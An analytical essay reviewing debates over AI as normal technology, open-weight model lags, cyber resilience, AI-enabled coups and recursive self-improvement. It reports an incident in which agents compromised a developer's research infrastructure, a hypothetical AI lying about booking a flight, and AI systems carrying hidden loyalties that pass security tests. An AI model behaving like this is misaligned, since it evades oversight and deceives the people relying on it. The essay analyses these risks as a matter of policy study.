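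Kapoor and Narayanan's closest precedent is automated bug-hunting. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders benefited more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rougher. When computer worms first appeared, 15-year-olds could take down leading websites, and government action might have reduced the damage.

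The history of worms and encryption is a strong argument against governments restricting each powerful digital technology as it arrives. It answers Thompson's worry about unforeseen dangers less well, because it can't show whether society could recover from every harm that AI might cause.

### How much time restriction buys

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the leading models, so restricting those models gains very little time. Figures from late 2026 mostly support this, but the gap is wider for hacking, where delay may be most useful.

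Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores on a general index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barry reported that the gap on cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

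Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test used. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, puts the lag at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be tuning open models to the public benchmarks, which would make the shorter estimates too low.

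The value of a half-year head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose that a constant share of exposed organisations fix a newly discovered weakness each month, and that attackers get a model able to exploit it either three or six and a half months after defenders do.

| Share of exposed organisations that fix the weakness each month (illustrative) | Fixed after 3 months | Fixed after 6.5 months |
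|---|---|---|
| 15% | 39% | 65% |
| 3% | 9% | 18% |

The longer delay protects another quarter of defenders where they are quick, but more than four fifths remain exposed under either delay where they are slow. Restriction and resilience therefore work best together, and a society that has neglected its defences gains little from keeping models secret. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities, but suggests that they undervalue a six-month delay for organisations that can use it.

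Some attackers can reach the better models in the meantime, although the table assumes they can't. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency says that hacking software originally built for defensive testing is now widely available, and that attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own computers.

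The report contains evidence for both sides. Open models have made attacks cheaper, which is a real drawback of spreading them, but the resellers show that keeping the weights private doesn't keep criminals out. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses was new, so the victims could in principle have fixed them beforehand, which fits the case for resilience.

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported early in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not then seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC described more AI-assisted attacks. The balance could be shifting toward attackers, or the agency may have been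 counting different things.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, some people warned that it would be a disaster in the wrong hands. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in the autumn that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level without much happening, and that a leak of Mythos would have been more or less fine. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. Weeks of turbulence without collapse are mild evidence for resilience, but we can infer very little from them about models that don't exist yet.

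### When the central project is the danger

Nonproliferation is based on the assumption that the few people who keep powerful AI are safer than the many who would otherwise get it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give reasons to doubt this. They argue that AI able to outperform experts in areas such as military planning, persuasion and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

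A coup has always needed soldiers and officials willing to carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this need. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader alone. The head of an AI project might build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass every security test and later turn against the government that bought them. Or a few insiders might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack until nobody could resist them.

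A single central project makes the last two dangers worse. If one supplier provides all of an army's AI, a conspirator could plant a hidden loyalty that affects the whole army. With three independent suppliers, the same conspirator might control a third of the systems and face opposition from the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about single points of failure, but with a computer worm instead of a conspirator.

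A coup is deliberate, so on its own it would count as misuse rather than structural risk. The structural risk is that the army and civil service could lose their power to refuse orders through ordinary decisions to save money and win wars, long before anyone planned a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends measures that lie between secrecy and open release. It says developers should check their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties. It also says governments should oversee AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent providers. A drawback of using several providers is that no single supplier can restrain an army that can buy elsewhere.

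A real case of exclusive access arose in early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies moved their own adoption of those standards up to the first half of 2027.

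Withholding the methods seems right, because replacing cryptography across the internet is slow and publication would have helped attackers before most defenders could act. The episode therefore supports temporary secrecy about a specific finding. That is much narrower than a ban on open models, and the companies chose it themselves. Two companies made such discoveries independently, which suggests that others will follow, so lasting protection has to come from a resilience measure, the new standards.

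It also left two companies and one government knowing about weaknesses in systems that people all over the world rely on. There is no evidence that any of them misused this knowledge, but outsiders have no good way to check, and for a while much of their safety depended on the restraint of a few organisations.

### A structural argument for central limits

Structural-risk theorists don't share a position on whether to restrict powerful models or spread them. Drago and Laine's view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They want developers to give ordinary people AI that strengthens human workers, and to see defences against catastrophe that don't require central control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a few developers may lead, provided that others share access and can inspect what those developers do. Kulveit and colleagues put more emphasis on limits, and suggest requiring human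 oversight of critical decisions and restricting how far AI systems may act autonomously or own assets.

The structural argument for limits that bind everyone is based on competition and doesn't assume superintelligence. Giving powerful models to more companies adds competitors and makes a voluntary agreement harder to sustain. Ten companies might keep a promise to preserve human oversight, but ten thousand almost certainly wouldn't unless a law made them.

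This is a good argument for central rules but a weaker one for nonproliferation. A legislature could require a responsible human to approve large layoffs or refusals of benefits while letting anyone download any model. Such a law would regulate how organisations use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer regulating AI's use to regulating its development, so the two schools could agree on quite a lot here.

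A country whose companies keep people in charge may lose trade to one whose companies don't, and it would then want a treaty holding both to the same rule. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would struggle to establish who really makes the decisions inside a foreign company. The treaty might therefore have to limit chips or training after all, because those are easier to count. That would bring back the powerful central authority that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

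### Can weakened institutions carry out the remedy?

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the weakness of their own proposal. Resilience needs new laws, money, cooperation between agencies and quick warnings to thousands of local organisations, and the American federal government has no strong reputation for doing these things competently. Decades of "accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" have reduced what it can do. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures their opponents also support, such as transparency and auditing. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone.

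Structural-risk theorists object that if AI weakens legislatures, agencies and the press, a plan that relies on them to protect society could fail when people need it most. This objection combines two problems, that institutions can't act and that they no longer have a reason to. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the first problem. Money and better procedures could help with it, but they wouldn't help if a government no longer depended on its citizens and so had little reason to protect them.

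Incentives are already part of the problem outside America too. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Britain's government can usually pass laws far more easily than America's, so veto points probably don't fully explain the weak security. Managers in any country have a reason to put off security, because it costs money now and its benefits are invisible when it works.

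Nonproliferation, like resilience, needs capable institutions. A licensing agency has to understand the models, resist lobbying and stay honest, and if it fails at any of these, there may be no other safeguard. With resilience, some measures can keep working when others fail. If Congress does nothing, software companies can still pay people who report flaws, and individual states can still fund security for their hospitals. The technical defences in the table can therefore survive a good deal of political decay. The first group, which protects the press and fair labour markets, depends far more on lawmakers who want to act, so resilience is a better answer to cyberattacks than to gradual disempowerment.

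Time may be short even for the technical part. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is coming to rely on AI faster than operators can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks, which are still a problem. They also expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in when something goes wrong. If they are right about the pace, this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will spread slowly where errors are dangerous, and it means dependence on AI is growing where society most needs to be able to recover.

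Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* answers the objection most directly, by proposing to build the institutions before anyone needs them. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but give governments the staff, information and adaptable legal powers to act quickly later. They expect the cost to fall mainly on taxpayers, with very little burden on AI companies. Governments would use the competence they have now to prepare for a time when they might have less. Kapoor and Narayanan could support most of this plan.

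But adaptable powers are useful to a bad government too, and an office that can inspect every AI company would be valuable to anyone planning the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe. The obvious safeguard is to divide the powers among several bodies that can block one another, but this adds veto points, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame for the state's inability to act.

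## Two statements of position: the 2025 joint article and the 2026 manifesto

People who think superintelligence may be only a few years away also support some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as audits and incident reports. In November 2025, the two and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the newsletter of the magazine Asterisk. A year later, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a manifesto for a new research organisation. During that year, AI companies automated a growing share of their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that this development would be the most likely to make them wrong.

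### A workshop that failed to find a disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop on AI forecasts. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none, though they still disagreed wildly about the long run. Carlini then brought together a larger group and wrote the first draft of the joint article, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised until it represented their views.

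The article makes eleven points, which fall into three groups.

| Group | What the signatories agree on |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). It may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. AI will matter at least as much as the internet. |
| Conditional claims | Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology. Strong AGI in the near future would not be. If AI improved itself rapidly in secret, that would be dangerous. |
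| Policies and the judgements behind them | Alignment is unsolved. AI must not control critical systems. Developers should accept transparency, audits and reporting. Governments need technical expertise. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. |

The other signatories fear a superintelligence that escapes control. They are not structural-risk theorists, and none of the eleven points deals with inequality or democratic decline. The article therefore doesn't settle whether slow institutional damage could become permanent, but its conditional claims are relevant to that question.

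### What strong AGI would change

The signatories describe strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agree that until such systems exist, people who lose a task to AI can probably move to another. Automating one part of AI research speeds up the research overall only moderately, because another part becomes the bottleneck. Strong AGI would break this pattern, because a system that adapts as well as the best people would also be better at moving to new tasks.

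Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect companies to develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, and they accept that if this happens, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they think nobody can build it in a laboratory, for instance by enlarging a language model. They think it would take a long period of feedback from real use. The *AI 2027* authors see current systems as forerunners of strong AGI and think it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

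The concession also matters to structural-risk theorists, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI that can take over new tasks as quickly as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor now agree that strong AGI would do this by definition. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such AI to arrive gradually, and for that case Narayanan and Kapoor say only that their framework could remain helpful and that the endpoint is too distant to plan for. Workers who gradually lost their bargaining power by 2060 would have had longer to prepare than workers who lost it in 2030, but they would otherwise be no better off.

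Narayanan and Kapoor's most definite statement against the structural premise is in Asterisk's joint article, where they expect that there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI for at least the next 50 years. This prediction is bold, but it leaves open how many workers those jobs would employ.

### The forecasts after a year

The signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match expert humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. One of these is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. According to its creators, Phan and colleagues, the best score on the full test in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, so the forecast looks on course.

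Progress has also been speeding up. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. An analysis from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

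Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score doesn't show the ability the test is supposed to measure. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) supports this argument. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on average, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

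The signatories had simpler, everyday failures in mind. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI asked to book a flight to Paris sometimes got lost in the airline's website and then lied about having booked it. Research at Epoch is much harder than booking a flight, so Epoch's test is only indirect evidence about such failures.

One shared forecast has already failed. The signatories expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. On 6 October 2026, less than a year after the article appeared, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported this when OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model was given a single prompt for most of the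 roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published a computer-checked version of the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In six papers dated 4 December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the main result comes with a computer-checked proof.

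The fact that people chose the problems is a weak defence of Narayanan and Kapoor, because a mathematician who solves a famous problem gets credit for the proof even if someone else posed it. A better defence is that mathematics has few of the bottlenecks they write about. A proof needs no clinical trial and no customers, and a computer can check it quickly. Their forecast of AI's abilities was too cautious, but this is weak evidence against their account of diffusion. The *AI 2027* authors signed the same forecast, and in the months before the article they had moved their median dates for strong AGI later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

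### How much of AI research is automatic

Recursive self-improvement would be a more serious test. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown.

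A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often the agents succeed. In October, they completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users' bills reached $23,000.

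Success rates on single tasks don't show how much faster research goes as a whole. A simple formula gives the upper limit:

$$S = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is the share of research work that AI does in almost no time, and $S$ is how many times faster the research becomes if the remaining work takes as long as before. Research goes twice as fast if AI automates half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Real gains would be smaller, because limited computing power also slows experiments.

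Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so the same figures can reassure one side and alarm the other. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep an essential part of the work indefinitely, while *AI 2027* predicts that this part will shrink to nothing. OpenAI's September data favoured Narayanan and Kapoor's view for the time being. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

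An estimate for Anthropic suggests a larger effect. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR found that the company's benchmark scores improved as much over the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help, so AI made progress about two thirds faster. Salvaggio is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. The redaction also shows how far companies are from the openness about self-improvement that the joint article recommends, although OpenAI has called for a legal duty to track such progress publicly.

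### Where human control could break

In their 2025 *guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave recursive self-improvement only a few sentences and a footnote, and wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to it.

In September 2026, Narayanan responded in a Substack note to Anthropic's figures on automation. He argued that delegating tasks to AI is far from automating them, and that automating tasks is still several steps away from faster progress and from an intelligence explosion. AI was already writing nearly all the code in some company teams without making software engineers obsolete. He predicted that even if AI did every task that people can clearly specify, people would still be needed for the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He did not base his argument on the current weaknesses of AI systems as researchers, such as poor judgement, because developers might soon overcome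 them.

In the same note, Narayanan called the human bottleneck "a good thing" because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control. He thinks people could lose that control under "full" recursive self-improvement, with no one in the loop. He therefore suggests that governments could regulate closed-loop AI research, which he considers a more important and more tractable target than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

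This is a notable change because Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer to regulate how organisations use AI, while a limit on closed-loop research would restrict how companies develop it, before any harm had occurred. By the standard Narayanan and Kapoor set out in May 2026, such a limit would be precautionary and need strong justification.

It also brings him close to the structural-risk theorists' account of competition. In the formula above, automating another 5% of the work speeds research up by only about a tenth when AI does half of it, but doubles the speed when AI already does 90%. Companies would therefore have the strongest incentive to remove their last human researchers when those researchers mattered most for control. A company that kept them as a precaution could fall far behind one that didn't.

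The *guide* also claimed that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It regained control using the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, but the episode suggests that control is harder than they thought, even for a leading developer working with systems far short of strong AGI.

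### The *AI 2027* team's objections

Members of the *AI 2027* team set out their disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* a few months before the joint article. They call the two about 75% allies and 25% opponents. Their main objection is that a self-improvement loop will probably begin within two to ten years and overturn every argument about what AI can't do.

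They also think Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. A hospital that takes years to approve a sepsis tool is among the most cautious organisations in the economy, but the boldest ones will determine the pace. The adopters that matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The events of 2026 support this quite well. OpenAI's researchers transformed how they worked within months, and the American military used AI to help choose targets very quickly, while effects on the wider economy stayed small. Slow average diffusion is less reassuring if the fastest adopters are also among the most powerful organisations.

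In discussing the limits to learning, they compare the two decades that developers spent on self-driving cars with the few months a teenager needs to learn to drive. They attribute the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets from each example, which AI developers may improve. The comparison leaves out the years the teenager has already spent learning to see and move, but it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades.

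They accept that controls outside an AI system are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. They say the right model for a much more capable system is espionage, where an agency with excellent locks must still worry that its own staff work for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a system without power can't become such an enemy. That answer again depends on organisations refusing to give the system power.

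Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because its true risk may be zero, but they do not apply the word to nuclear war. The most damaging objection is to this distinction. AI Futures replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. AI Futures adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's systemic risks would also count as speculative, because nobody yet knows whether AI will make social trust worse or better.

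This objection seems right. Inequality and mistrust have many historical precedents, but whether AI will increase them is an open question that research could help to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor can still put systemic risks first because the mechanisms are familiar or because action against them is useful in any case, but not merely because the other risks are uncertain. The objection also supports the structural school, since the lack of a measured probability doesn't make permanent disempowerment a less legitimate worry than the erosion of trust.

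### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor decided against a point-by-point reply because they thought the critics had mostly talked past them. In the *guide*, published in September 2025, they explain why a compromise between the two views is hard to find. Each is a worldview with its own assumptions, vocabulary and way of reading evidence, so someone who picks ideas from both may end up with contradictory ones. They conclude that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about the whole worldview.

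The two sides disagree even about how much AI is used today. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The *guide* cites a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024. Both figures can support a claim about how widely AI has spread, depending on what counts as serious use. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly conclude that better measurement of the present would do more good than further predictions.

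The *guide* also contains the best argument against its own claim about the middle ground. It explains that its economic case, which rests on barriers to diffusion, hardly overlaps with its safety case, which rests on controlling AI without aligning it. It says a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. Someone can therefore consistently expect slow diffusion but doubt that institutions will keep control of AI, which is roughly the position Kulveit and colleagues defend.

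oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), makes a related point from outside both schools. The blogger grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about diffusion, but argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Slow adoption is evidence about the institutions that adopt a technology and tells us little about where the technology will eventually lead. The post's own case for a radical change rests mostly on AI's general abilities, and it pays less attention to the incentives that structural-risk theorists emphasise.

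### The missing quadrant

The manifesto of November 2026 announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues build it on four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
2. Human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will.
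3. Institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.
4. Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

They then place themselves on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. Technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down because they share that expectation. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them are at the bottom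 right. STABL belongs at the top right, with people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. Its founders call this quadrant "missing" because they think only a few people already work there.

Medicine shows how the quadrants differ. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. A defender of existing institutions answers that clinical trials take years, and often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether trials could safely become faster, for example by using computer simulation or redesigning the regulator.

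Structural-risk theorists are hard to place on this chart. Kulveit and colleagues take AI's potential very seriously and write almost entirely about institutions, so they would belong at the top right with STABL if the horizontal axis measured attention to institutions. But they fear that AI will change institutions' goals, and the axis measures whether institutions slow AI down or shape its effects. A ministry could adopt AI slowly, keep every formal procedure and still lose its reasons to serve the public. The third thesis comes closest to this fear, since institutions that need reform "to keep serving their purpose" might otherwise stop serving it. But it doesn't distinguish institutions that have become too clumsy to help people from those that no longer have much to gain by helping them.

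### What changed after April 2025

The clearest change concerns recursive self-improvement. The original essay barely discussed it, but the manifesto makes measuring it the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced quickly, and open-ended work. In the first results from CRUX, their programme of long, messy tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This result and the autumn's mathematics fit their account of the chasm well. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which commits them to looking regularly for evidence against their own view.

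Their language about institutions has also become stronger. In 2025 they argued that keeping control of AI required no "drastic policy interventions", and described its effects as largely continuous with those of earlier technologies. The manifesto opens by saying that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, because the first is about controlling AI and the second is about adapting to it. The *guide* had also already criticized "sclerotic institutions". Still, the idea that AI is normal becomes less reassuring the more reform a society needs to adapt safely.

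The core of the causal argument has not changed. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to improve quickly and effects to follow only as fast as organisations adapt, and they still prefer resilience to keeping AI in a few hands. They called AI transformative from the start, so the first thesis is a change of emphasis at most. The four theses also leave the question of permanence as it stood in April 2025. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutions to adapt, but give no new reason to think that institutions that fail to adapt could later recover.

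STABL's founders treat a bottleneck as the starting point of analysis, and often as something to widen so that people can enjoy AI's benefits. They will have to face the problem that some bottlenecks may also protect people. Narayanan's note treats the human bottleneck in AI research as a safeguard, and on Kulveit and colleagues' theory, people have influence over institutions largely because institutions can't work without them. Patients would lose little of that influence if drug trials were faster, but claimants might lose a good deal if the officials who review refused benefits were removed, even if every claim went through more quickly.
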